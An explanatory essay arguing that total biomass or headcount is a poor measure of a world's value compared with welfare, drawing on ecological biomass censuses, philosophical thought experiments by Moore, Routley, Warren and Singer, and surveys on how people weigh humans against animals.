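# Total biomass or welfare: why the amount of life is a poor measure of what matters

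## What does it mean to judge a world by how much life it contains?

Biomass is the mass of living matter, whether in a bacterium, a tree trunk or a person. To judge a world by its biomass is to think that, other things being equal, more living matter makes it better. Another way is to judge it by welfare, which is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. On this view, a world is better when the lives in it go better, and biomass matters only as far as it affects those lives.

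Biomass and welfare are different quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. They often rise together, though, because people and animals depend on forests, crops and soil. This makes them easy to confuse, and a phrase like "more life" makes it easier still.

### Four quantities under one name

"More life" can mean more living mass, more individual organisms, more species or more welfare. Biologists routinely distinguish between the first three. Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life* points out that counting individuals makes very different groups hard to compare, because small organisms can be extremely numerous and still account for a tiny share of living matter.

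Water makes up much of most organisms, so a biomass figure depends on whether biologists report fresh weight, dry weight or the weight of the carbon alone. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimate that the world's land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) weigh about 300 million tonnes dry, which is roughly 1,000 million tonnes fresh or 150 million tonnes of carbon. A headcount avoids this problem by counting individual organisms, whatever their kind or size, so one mite adds as much to the total as one elephant.

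We can rank three hectares (each the area of a square with 100-metre sides) in the wet tropics by how much life they contain: one of old-growth rainforest, one of cattle pasture, and one city block with 300 residents. The number of residents is an assumption, and the figures behind the ranking come from surveys in different places, so only the rough order matters.

| | Rainforest | Pasture | City block |
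|---|---|---|---|
| Living mass (as carbon) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Headcount (microbes left out) | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Species | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Welfare of people and larger animals | unclear | unclear | 1st, if the residents live well |

The forest has by far the most biomass. *Aboveground forest biomass varies across continents, ecological zones and successional stages* (Rozendaal, Requena Suarez and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 307 dry tonnes per hectare for old-growth rainforest in the Americas. That is about 144 tonnes of carbon, counting only the above-ground parts of living trees. *Global distribution of soil fauna functional groups and their estimated litter consumption* (Heděnec, Jiménez and colleagues, 2022) reports 9.9 tonnes of fine roots per hectare of tropical grassland, or roughly 5 tonnes of carbon, and the grass blades and cattle add a little more. *The biomass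 distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all human bodies together contain 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 8 kilograms per person, so the city block's 300 residents contain 2.4 tonnes, a sixtieth of what the trees hold. The order would change if only soil animals were counted, because Heděnec and colleagues find more soil-animal mass in tropical grassland than in tropical forest.

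Headcounts consist mostly of nematodes, which are microscopic roundworms. The median in *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* is 859 worms per 100 grams of dry soil. The top ten centimetres of a hectare contain roughly a thousand tonnes of dry soil, so a typical hectare has between eight and nine billion nematodes, about as many as there are people on Earth. The table ranks pasture above forest because one survey in a limestone landscape, *The Soil Biota Composition along a Progressive Succession of Secondary Vegetation*, found that nematode density fell steadily from grassland to shrubland to forest. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since temperate broadleaf forests have some of the highest densities in the global database. Concrete covers most of the city block's soil, so the block presumably comes last unless only people are counted.

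The pasture ranks last by number of species. Jiménez and Lavelle, in *The invasion and degradation of pastures due to biologically created soil compaction*, report 151 kinds of larger soil invertebrate in Amazonian forest and 48 in the pasture that replaces it. The city ranks second based on evidence from Bavaria, where Uhler, Redlich and colleagues (2021), in *Relationship of insect biomass and richness with land use*, ran 179 insect traps across forests, meadows, arable fields and settlements. They estimate that settlements have 78% of the forest's insect mass but 89% of its insect species, while arable fields have 89% of the mass but only 73% of the species. They conclude that neither measure is a safe substitute for the other. The Bavarian order may not hold in the tropics, or even elsewhere in the temperate zone. Another survey, *Effects of land cover and protected areas on flying insect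 diversity*, found less insect mass and fewer species in forests.

Other surveys show a similar mismatch on a larger scale. Rosenberg and colleagues found the greatest mass of soil arthropods per square metre in tropical and subtropical forests, but the greatest number, about 200,000 per square metre, in boreal forests. *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails* (Potapov, Guerra and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 131,422 springtails, which are tiny soil arthropods, per square metre in tundra and 5,831 in tropical forest. The number of springtail species at a site did not predict the number of individuals.

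Welfare differs from the other measures. If only people and larger animals have it, the city block probably comes first, provided its residents' lives go well. Unlike mass, welfare can be negative, so if their lives go badly enough, the block comes last, behind an empty car park. Eight billion nematodes could change the ranking only if nematodes can fare well or badly at all.

### Good in itself, or good for something else

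Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out the standard way to tell them apart, which is to keep asking why a thing is good until the answers run out. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we go on to ask why pleasure is good, we eventually reach something that we can only say is just good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

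A standing forest is good because its trees hold soil on the slope and keep carbon out of the air. That is good because it limits floods and heat, which hurt people and animals, and it is bad when people and animals get hurt. This chain of reasons starts with living matter but ends with harm to people and animals. Living matter is useful and often indispensable, but people disagree about whether more of it is also good in itself.

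The view that life is intrinsically good is respectable. The philosopher William Frankena put "life" first on his list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest in the literature. But its place on the list doesn't by itself justify judging a world by its tonnes of biomass. Someone can believe that being alive is good for the creature that is alive, or that it is good for the universe to contain some life, without believing that the second billion tonnes adds as much value as the first.

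In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is intrinsically good by asking whether it would be good if it existed entirely alone. For biomass, we can apply the test to a planet with a mat of algae across its oceans, where nothing ever feels anything and no visitor ever arrives. Some people judge that planet better than bare rock. But anyone who thinks the amount of biomass is intrinsically good must also think the planet would be better if the mat were twice as thick, and far fewer people think that.

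Moore's own use of the test should make people who judge a world by its welfare cautious too. He used it against the view that only pleasure is good, and thought it absurd to prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty.

### Indicators and targets

Ecologists have good reasons to weigh living things, none of which requires believing that more is better. Bar-On and colleagues want to measure the carbon that organisms hold and model how elements cycle through the planet. Rozendaal and colleagues used more than 25,000 forest plots to revise the default figures that countries use to report their forest carbon under international climate rules. In 2015, 84 of 99 tropical countries still relied on such defaults. Brown, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) explain in *Soil macrofauna communities in Brazilian land-use systems* that soil scientists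 count and weigh earthworms, ants and beetles because these animals react strongly to changes in land use, which makes them useful evidence of disturbance and soil quality.

In each case biomass is an indicator, a quantity people watch because it carries information about something else. A target is a quantity an agent tries to maximize, and the same number can be either. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Accounts of well being*, quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health, are an indicator of welfare because health is easier to measure and the two usually go together.

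The distinction matters because an indicator is reliable only under the conditions in which people have checked it. An agent who raises the number by any available means can easily create other conditions. Jiménez and Lavelle describe a case in which high biomass accompanied damaged soil, although nobody was trying to maximize biomass. When farmers turn Amazonian forest into pasture, heavy machinery and later the cattle compact the soil, and most of the native soil animals disappear. An opportunistic earthworm, *Pontoscolex corethrurus*, takes their place and reaches more than 450 kilograms per hectare, nearly 90% of the mass of all the larger soil invertebrates. It deposits over 100 tonnes of casts per hectare. In the rainy season the casts plug the surface and turn it to airless mud, which releases more methane. In the dry season the ground cracks, roots cannot draw water, and the plants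 die back in patches.

This field is excellent if judged by the mass of its soil animals. The rainforest plots in *Energy and biomass distribution in soil food webs* had about 66 kilograms of soil animals per hectare, fresh weight, in the litter and the top five centimetres of soil. The two surveys differ in place and method, so the gap is only suggestive. A manager told to maximise worm mass would ask for more of the same, while an ecologist who also tracked species counts and soil structure would see that something had gone wrong.

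### Welfare, and who can have it

Welfare, or well-being, is what is intrinsically good for someone. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is a means to welfare. The word "for" is essential to the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good in its way but not good for the painting. The same entry gives the standard illustration of negative welfare, in which someone in terrible agony that will never end has a life that is worse for them than no life at all.

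Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

Hedonism, which goes back to ancient Greece, holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), one of its best-known modern advocates, measured pleasure and pain by their duration and intensity. Critics often compare eighty years of a rich human life with the life of an oyster that feels a very faint pleasure. If only duration and intensity count, the oyster's life would be the better choice if it lasted long enough, but many people would refuse it at any length. Robert Nozick also challenged hedonism by imagining an "experience machine" that would give its users any experiences they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while they in fact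 wrote nothing. He thought it would be a mistake to plug in.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. These theories easily explain what is wrong with life in the machine, since its user wanted to write the novel and has not. Desires that are not worth having are harder to account for. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, with a free and endless supply to satisfy it. Taking the drug would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life but, it seems, nothing of value. Defenders usually reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should count for more.

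According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, make a person's life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Critics usually object that it is elitist to tell people something is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers respond with a hybrid view, in which the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

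Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories agree about most choices between human lives, but they differ more over which organisms have welfare at all. As far as anyone knows, grass doesn't feel or want anything, so it has no welfare under hedonism or desire theories. An objective list theory could in principle count health or growth as part of welfare, and grass can have both.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, comfort or fear. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake, so that harming it can be wrong even if nobody else minds. Many philosophers think that all sentient beings are moral patients and that nothing else is. This is a moral claim that does not follow from the definitions, so someone can think without contradiction that trees feel nothing but are still moral patients.

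What is good for someone may not make the world better. If John is a villain, his good health is good for him, but one can still deny that it is a good thing. Welfarism, the view that well-being is all that ultimately matters in morality, simply assumes that the two are linked. Anyone who wants to make welfare the target needs welfarism or something close to it, just as anyone who wants to maximise biomass needs the claim that a thicker mat of algae makes the world better.

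### How much there is, and who gets it

An aggregate value depends on the total amount of something. Biomass, headcount and total welfare are all aggregates. To compare worlds by one of them, we add up the tonnes, the individuals or each individual's welfare, and the world with the larger total counts as better. Utilitarianism in its standard form ranks outcomes this way, since it requires people to maximize total well-being.

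A distributive value depends on how a total is spread among individuals. Ten people with fifty units of welfare between them might have five each, or one might have all fifty and the rest none. Anyone who prefers the even split values something the total does not measure. This issue hardly arises for biomass, because it is not unjust to a tree if a neighbouring tree holds most of the carbon in their hectare.

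## What does replacing people with other organisms show?

If living mass were all that made a world good, it would not matter which organisms the mass belonged to. The world's 8 billion people weigh roughly 0.4 billion tonnes (fresh weight, or about 50 kilograms each, children included). To test whether we believe that only mass matters, suppose they all vanished and an equal mass of other organisms replaced them.

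If every person were replaced by an equal mass of bacteria, or of timber in living trees, the Earth would carry exactly as many tonnes of life as before, but most people would think the world had become much worse. The replacement could instead be ants. If an ant weighs five milligrams, it would take ten million ants to replace each person and about 80 quadrillion to replace humanity. Most people would probably still call this a terrible loss, but with less confidence, because ants might feel something and there would be so many of them. The replacement could also be a mixture of thousands of species, from mosses to beetles to fish. Anyone who values variety for its own sake may prefer this world to the one with the extra bacteria. The two have the same mass, so that preference is also a reason to doubt that mass is all that counts.

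### The logic of the test

A replacement test compares two worlds that are equal on some measure but differ in who or what lives in them. Here, one world has people and the other has extra bacteria of the same total mass instead. If a world's value depended only on its living mass, the two worlds would be equally good. So if one is better than the other, value does not depend on mass alone.

Suppose that V = f(M), where V is a world's value, M is its living mass and f is any function. Then any two worlds with equal mass have equal value, so a single pair with equal mass and unequal value refutes the supposition. This is true even if each extra tonne matters less than the one before, since that only changes f. Someone who thinks the world with bacteria is better than the world with people must also reject the view that only mass matters.

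Headcount fails in the same way. If we replaced 8 billion people with 8 billion ants, which would weigh about 40 tonnes in total, or with the nematodes from one hectare of ordinary soil, the number of organisms would stay the same. Using both measures together doesn't solve the problem, because 8 billion young trees of 50 kilograms each would match humanity in both number and weight.

The test shows only that value doesn't depend on living mass alone. Living mass could still matter alongside other things, just as a rectangle's area depends on its height as well as its width. So the test doesn't show that life has no value. Nor does it show that only humans count, since someone who thinks a world full of elephants would be as good as ours can accept every step. And it doesn't establish that welfare is the right measure, because people differ from bacteria in knowledge and friendship as well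 as in how their lives go.

### Removing other explanations

People might object to the overnight swap for reasons unrelated to how good the resulting world is, most obviously because it kills everyone. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) surveyed people about killing ten individuals to save a hundred. Only 4.2% of participants thought it right to kill ten humans to save 100 pigs, and 83.8% said it would never be right, however many pigs it saved. But 46.5% also said it would never be right to kill ten humans to save any number of other humans. These participants presumably didn't think ten people are worth more than a million, so at least some of their resistance was to the killing itself.

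We can remove killing from the comparison by imagining two planets that nobody has settled yet. Both will have the same forests, soils and seas, but one will also have 8 billion people whose lives go well, and the other will have an extra 0.4 billion tonnes of bacteria. Whichever we choose, nobody dies or loses existing projects or relationships. The projects and friendships that people on the first planet will have are part of what we are comparing.

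This version faces a new objection from the prior existence view, which holds that we should do what is best for those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The planets' future inhabitants are in neither group, so the view seems to give no reason to choose one planet over the other. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his book *Practical Ethics*, rejects this view using a case from Parfit. A woman who plans to conceive learns that a child conceived now will have a significant disability, while a child conceived three months later will not. If she doesn't wait, her child has no grounds for complaint, because its life is worth living and waiting would have produced a different child from a different egg and sperm. Parfit still expects us to agree that she should wait. If she should, it makes sense to compare lives that might exist with others that might exist instead,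 and choosing between the planets requires only that comparison.

Another worry is that we favour our own species. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) found in *Humans first* that this tendency is strong. They asked 250 American adults who should get a life-saving medicine when there was only enough for a cognitively impaired human or a chimpanzee. The instructions described two levels of mental capacity, and said that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same capacities and that all could suffer equally. When both patients were at the higher level, 78.0% of participants favoured the human. When the human was at the lower level and the chimpanzee at the higher, 66.0% still favoured the human and 13.6% the chimpanzee. In a follow-up with 253 adults, some of the chimpanzees had human-level or superhuman minds. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53.3% chose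 the human and 28.9% the chimpanzee.

Later experiments in the same series suggest two motives. Many participants thought that members of any species should put their own kind first, which is a form of loyalty and weak evidence about whose life is worth more. Some also treated humans as more valuable in an absolute sense.

This kind of loyalty might distort a human's judgment about people and bacteria. We could reduce that risk by imagining that the first planet is home to intelligent non-human beings who tell jokes, bring up children and study the stars. A better test is to put humans on both planets and change only how their lives go, so that 8 billion people flourish on the first and 8 billion live in constant agony on the second. Mass, headcount and species are then identical, so neither they nor a preference for humans can explain why the first planet is better.

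Finally, the comparison should exclude how useful or harmful each kind of life is to others. Trees and bacteria are useful to people, and people are often bad for forests and wild animals. An ecologist might prefer the bacterial planet simply because its animals would be safe from settlers. So we should suppose that the settlers leave the wildlife alone and that nobody ever harvests anything from the other planet.

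### Moore's two worlds

Moore's test of imagining a thing entirely alone also removes its surroundings. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, points out that Moore used the test to compare the value of two things as well as to judge them singly. His best-known example compares two worlds, in reply to the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature apart from any possible human contemplation of it. Moore imagined one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that was "simply one heap of filth", neither of which any human being could ever see. He thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist.

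The replacement test only requires us to judge whether a planet of bacteria is exactly as good as the alternative, not how good it is in itself.

Moore later gave up his view. Even in *Principia Ethica*, he thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of someone's awareness of it. By 1912 it seemed to him that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience. If bacteria experience nothing, then on his later view a planet with only bacteria would have no value, however large its biomass.

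### The last man and the virus

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field emerged in the early 1970s by challenging the assumption that humans are morally superior to other species. *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (Routley 1973) presents a well-known thought experiment in which the last man to survive the collapse of the world sets about destroying every living thing he can, painlessly, we may suppose. Routley thought a core principle of Western ethics was that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. This principle permits what the last man does, but Routley thought his actions were clearly wrong and concluded that the principle is false.

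Lamb presents the argument as a *modus tollens* ("if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P"). If the principle is true, the last man's acts are permissible. They aren't permissible, so the principle isn't true. The replacement test has the same form, and both arguments are only as strong as the judgement in their second step.

We may object to the last man for reasons other than the loss of biomass. Besides destroying living matter, he kills animals that might have had good lives, wipes out species and seems to act for no reason. In Routley's second case, a large population knows that radiation has left it unable to reproduce. These last people humanely kill every wild animal, empty the seas of fish, and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. Unlike the last man, they may have a reason, which is just to meet their own reasonable needs. Routley condemns them too, because they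 have "simplified and largely destroyed all the natural ecosystems". But a plantation is full of living matter, and his complaint would stand even if it held as many tonnes as the forest it replaced. So on Routley's own account, loss of mass can't be all that is wrong.

His two cases also concern what people may do, not how good a world is, and an act can be wrong without making the world worse. Lamb notes that the 1973 paper never claims that living things have intrinsic value, although later philosophers often drew that conclusion from it.

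The philosopher Stanley Benn soon applied the same idea to works of art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would have another reason for regret if some outstanding pieces perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. Those who do feel about paintings much as Routley felt about forests, even though paintings were never alive. A sense that it would be wrong to destroy something after we are gone is therefore weak evidence that life in particular has value.

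Mary Anne Warren's virus case is instead an objection to the view that only welfare matters. In the version told by The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021), a laboratory virus wipes out all human and animal life. Warren thinks it would be worse if the virus wiped out all plant life as well. Assuming that plants can't fare well or badly, the two outcomes are equal in welfare and differ only in whether plants survive. They would be equally good if value depended on welfare alone, so anyone who agrees with Warren must think that something else matters too.

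Defenders of welfare can also explain a preference for the plants' survival by pointing out that plants might allow new animals with welfare to evolve one day. We can rule this out by supposing that the sun will sterilise the planet within a century. Some people will then care less about the plants, though others won't. Even a firm judgement in the plants' favour wouldn't show that biomass is what matters, because plants also bring beauty, species and ecosystems. To isolate mass, we would have to compare a surviving rainforest with an equal mass of algae, and people who agree with Warren may well prefer the rainforest.

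### Can a new animal make up for a dead one?

Singer discusses a replacement in which welfare stays the same. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since there would be no pigs without it. The replaceability argument generalises this to the claim that we may kill an animal if we replace it with another whose life will be as pleasant as the first one's would have been.

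Singer thinks that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare must accept the replaceability argument in principle. On that view, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another without spilling. He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure can't exist apart from a being who feels it. He also points out that the argument can't justify factory farming, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit. And if the argument applies to animals, it must also apply to humans at a similar mental level, such as clones bred as organ donors whose minds never develop beyond an infant's.

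He himself holds that only some beings are replaceable. A being with no sense of its own future has no wish that a painless death would frustrate. A self-aware being may want to go on living, and the birth of someone else doesn't make up for frustrating that desire. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that utilitarians can't draw this line. If other people's preferences can outweigh my desire to live, he asked, why can't new preferences created to replace it do the same?

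Singer replies that it isn't good in itself to create a desire and then satisfy it. We don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water. He suggests treating each unsatisfied preference as a debit, which satisfaction cancels. But everyone has some unsatisfied desires, so on this model even a very happy life has a slightly negative total, and it would have been better if none of us had existed. To avoid that conclusion, Singer adds a second kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and he admits that it isn't easy to say what to do when the two kinds conflict.

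Other philosophers have challenged Singer on both points. Responding to the chapter, Leslie Francis argued that greater satisfactions elsewhere could still outweigh a debit, which leaves Hart's objection unanswered. Another respondent argued that a cow walking towards greener grass already has an interest in the future, so fewer animals are replaceable than Singer supposes.

Singer also describes a comparison that involves no killing. The Nonsentient Universe never contains any sentient life. In the Peopled Universe, several billion people lead rich and full lives, and in the Happy Sheep Universe the only sentient beings are contented sheep. It seems obvious to Singer that the second and third universes are both better than the first, but he finds it difficult to think of an argument that would persuade someone who disagrees. The Nonsentient Universe could be full of forests, and his reasons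 for ranking it last would be the same. He raises the sheep as an objection to hedonistic utilitarians, who rank universes by their surplus of pleasure over pain. These utilitarians would have to prefer the Happy Sheep Universe if it had enough sheep to produce a greater surplus than the people do.

### How people trade humans against animals

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 American adults which of two sinking boats they would save if they could save only one. In half of the main questions, one boat held one person and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs. The other half used pigs instead, and some questions set one animal against several people. Participants could also say they couldn't decide.

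| One against one | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the person, not the dog | 85% | 35% |
| Saved the dog, not the person | 8% | 28% |
| Saved the person, not the pig | 93% | 57% |
| Saved the pig, not the person | 3% | 18% |

When there were 100 dogs, 61% of the adults still saved the one person, while 71% of the children saved the dogs. Kahane and Caviola report that with 100 pigs, over 77% of adults saved the person and 53% of children saved the pigs. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent people, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animal minds don't seem to explain the gap. In a second experiment with new participants, Wilks and colleagues asked what a man who always does the right thing would do. The answers were much the same, so the children weren't simply expressing a fondness for dogs.

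A hundred dogs weigh far more than one person, so the adults who saved the person weren't choosing by number or total mass. The control questions set one person against ten plates and against ten worms. The researchers excluded 28 children who failed both, judging that they hadn't understood the task, though including them didn't change the main findings. The researchers therefore assumed that a child who understood the question would save one person rather than ten worms.

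In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of species from that of intelligence. They told children and adults a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, while all of them could feel pain and emotion equally. They averaged participants' choices of whom to rescue on a scale from −1 (everyone saved the person) to 1 (everyone saved the monkey). When the two were equally clever, adults scored −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain, and children scored −0.14 and −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, adults were closer to evenly split, at −0.20 and −0.09, and children leaned towards the monkey, at 0.41 and 0.45.

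Numbers mattered to adults as well. In Spain, the researchers also compared one clever person with five equally clever monkeys, and the adults' average moved from −0.60 to 0.16. This seems at odds with the American adults who chose one person over 100 dogs, though a story about talking monkeys may have led people to think differently.

These experiments show a good deal about partiality, but they don't test replacement. Participants chose whom to rescue in imaginary emergencies, which isn't the same as judging which world is better. The choices were between humans and other mammals, and no question involved a planet of bacteria. All the participants lived in Western countries.

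### How much can such judgements prove?

In a critique of Routley first presented in 1975, Don Mannison asked what we could say to someone who doesn't share the intuition about the last man. A survey could show which answer most people give, but not whether it is right. Mannison held that a world without valuers is a world without values. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object to securing human priority by building it into the definition of words like "moral" or "value", since we can always ask why anyone should accept the definition. The same objection applies to defining a better world as one with more life in it.

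Intuitions can also come from bias. Kahane and Caviola describe an experiment in which participants judged it more wrong to kill ten permanently unconscious patients to save 100 others like them than to kill ten puppies to save 100 puppies, even though they were told that the patients could no longer feel anything. In another study, people who gave more weight to species membership also tended to score higher on measures of racism (a correlation of 0.32) and sexism (0.41). Kahane and Caviola conclude that the defensible gap between humans and animals is considerably smaller than most people believe, but they think it goes too far, on present evidence, to dismiss the sense of human superiority as mere group bias that deserves no weight.

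This weakens the ant version of the test more than the others. If we exaggerate our own importance, we may be too quick to dismiss 80 quadrillion ants, especially as nobody can picture that many. The case of bacteria or trees is more secure, provided they feel nothing. The comparison between people who flourish and the same people in agony is more secure still, because it involves no other species. Someone who thinks that only mass matters can say without contradiction that those two planets are equally good. But that is very hard to believe, and few people who want more life would be happy to say it.

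## What would the world look like if each count were maximised?

The replacement test stipulates two worlds, one with people and one with extra bacteria. Someone maximising living mass or headcount would have to start from the Earth as it is, and it isn't obvious that the result would be as strange. The outcome depends on which organisms supply most of each quantity today and on what limits their growth.

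### A census of living mass

Bar-On and colleagues combined hundreds of studies and estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. They give each figure an uncertainty factor, roughly equivalent to a 95% confidence interval. For bacteria the factor is ten, so the true mass could plausibly be as little as a tenth of the best estimate or as much as ten times it.

| | Best estimate (billion tonnes of carbon) | Plausible range |
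|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 375–540 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 7–700 |
| Fungi | 12 | 4–36 |
| Archaea (single-celled, like bacteria) | 7 | 0.5–90 |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and others) | 4 | 1–16 |
| Animals | 2 | 0.4–10 |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 0.01–4 |
| All | 550 | 320–940 |

Most animal mass is in marine arthropods, such as crustaceans (1 billion tonnes), and fish (0.7 billion). Livestock account for 0.1 billion tonnes, people for 0.06 billion and all wild mammals for 0.007 billion. One crustacean species, Antarctic krill, has about as much mass as humanity.

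Bar-On and colleagues are about 90% confident that plants outweigh every other kingdom, but this depends on counting wood as living matter. Stems and trunks make up about 70% of plant mass and have very little biological activity. *The Woody Planet* estimates that they contain 315 billion tonnes of carbon, more than half of all biomass. *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* treats 90% of plant carbon as non-living wood, which would leave plants with 45 billion tonnes of living carbon, less than the best estimate for bacteria.

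Bacteria raise a similar problem, because about 90% of their mass lies deep underground or below the seafloor, where cells can take thousands of years to replace themselves. If we leave out the wood and these deep bacteria, plants come first again, with 150 billion tonnes of roots and leaves compared with 9 billion tonnes of bacteria. An ecologist can pick whichever definition suits the question, but someone who thinks tonnes of life make a world good has to say whether the dead core of a tree trunk counts, because the answer may determine whether they should plant trees or feed bacteria.

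Estimates of microbial biomass have also changed a great deal. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998), in *Prokaryotes*, estimated that bacteria and archaea contain 350 to 550 billion tonnes of carbon, almost as much as plants, and placed most of it in sediment under the oceans. Researchers later sampled more of the seabed and, according to Bar-On and colleagues, cut the estimate for deep marine microbes about a hundredfold. *The biomass and biodiversity of the continental subsurface* gives a total of 23 to 31 billion tonnes for all bacteria and archaea, compared with 77 billion in Bar-On and colleagues' estimate. If the lower figure is right, the total for all life is closer to 500 billion tonnes than 550 billion.

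The fungal estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, and basic surveys are still under way. In June, *Fungi take up more mass than people* (Brookshire, 2026) reported on the first global map of the underground networks that fungi form among plants.

### Headcounts

Bacteria and archaea have by far the highest headcount. Whitman and colleagues estimated 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ cells, where 10³⁰ is a 1 followed by thirty zeros. BioNumbers' *Number of cells of bacteria and archaea estimated to inhabit Earth* now gives about 10³⁰, or more than 100 billion billion for each person.

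Nematodes are the most numerous animals. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019) used 6,759 soil samples to estimate that the world's topsoil contains 4.4 × 10²⁰ of them, give or take 15%, or 55 billion per person. Their total fresh weight is about 0.3 billion tonnes, compared with 0.4 billion for humanity. The true number is probably higher, since the estimate covers only the top 15 centimetres of soil and some extraction methods miss more than half the worms in a sample.

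Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, over 95% of them mites and springtails. Ants are much rarer, though estimates of their number have risen. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson once suggested 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, assuming that ants make up 1% of all insects. The figure for all insects came from extrapolating densities in south-east England to the world's land surface, which its author called a "questionable occupation". *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) used 489 field studies to estimate 20 quadrillion ants (2 × 10¹⁶), or 2.5 million per person. Rosenberg and colleagues later estimated 50 quadrillion, with a range of 10 to 90 quadrillion, excluding ants that live in trees. Replacing humanity with an equal mass of ants would take about 80 quadrillion, which might be several times as many as now exist.

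Ants are often said to weigh as much as people, but the 2022 estimate puts their carbon at only a fifth of humanity's.

The number of species is harder to estimate than mass or headcount. *How many species are there on Earth?* (Wiens, 2023) reports estimates from 2 million to 3 trillion. The usual figure is 8.75 million, though about 80% of those species are hypothetical. Taxonomists had catalogued just over 2.2 million by 2025, about a million of them insects, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Distribution of biomass on the planet*.

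| What we count | What comes first today | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Living mass | Plants, mostly as wood | 0.01% |
| Individuals of any kind (viruses left out) | Bacteria and archaea | About 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Individual animals | Nematodes | At most 1 in 55 billion |
| Named species | Insects | 1 in 2.2 million |

Measuring the mass that organisms produce each year would change the order again. The ocean's plants and algae contain about 1 billion tonnes of carbon, a tiny fraction of what land plants contain, yet they produce about as much new living matter in a year. This is because many are microscopic and replace themselves within days. A tree adds little each year but keeps what it has added, so a measure of the mass alive at one moment favours slow-living organisms such as trees.

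### Why maximising a sum favours one kind

These rankings describe the world today. To see what a maximiser would do to it, suppose that an agent can create organisms of several kinds. Each individual of kind *i* adds an amount vᵢ to the total and uses up an amount cᵢ of some limited resource, such as light. If nᵢ is the number of individuals of that kind and R is the amount of the resource available, the agent's problem is to make

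v₁n₁ + v₂n₂ + v₃n₃ + …

as large as possible while keeping

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ + … ≤ R.

The value v is the mass of one individual when the total is biomass, and 1 for every organism when the total is headcount. The ratio v/c is how much each unit of the resource adds to the total when the agent uses it for that kind of organism.

Let r be the highest of these ratios. Then no vᵢ exceeds r × cᵢ, so the total cannot exceed r × R. The agent reaches that maximum only by using the whole budget on the kind with the highest ratio, because a unit used on any other kind yields less. If two kinds tie for the highest ratio, any mixture of the two is equally good, but an exact tie would be a coincidence.

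Here is an example with three organisms and invented numbers. For now, each can live without the others.

| | Tree | Deer | Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,000 kg | 60 kg | 0.001 kg |
| Light needed per day | 100 units | 20 units | 0.001 units |
| Mass per unit of light | 10 kg | 3 kg | 1 kg |
| Individuals per unit of light | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,000 |

With 12,000 units of light a day, the agent could have 120 trees weighing 120,000 kilograms, 600 deer weighing 36,000 kilograms, or 12 million beetles weighing 12,000 kilograms. Splitting the light equally gives 40 trees, 200 deer and 4 million beetles, which weigh 56,000 kilograms altogether. So the agent will choose only trees to maximise total mass, or only beetles to maximise the number of individuals.

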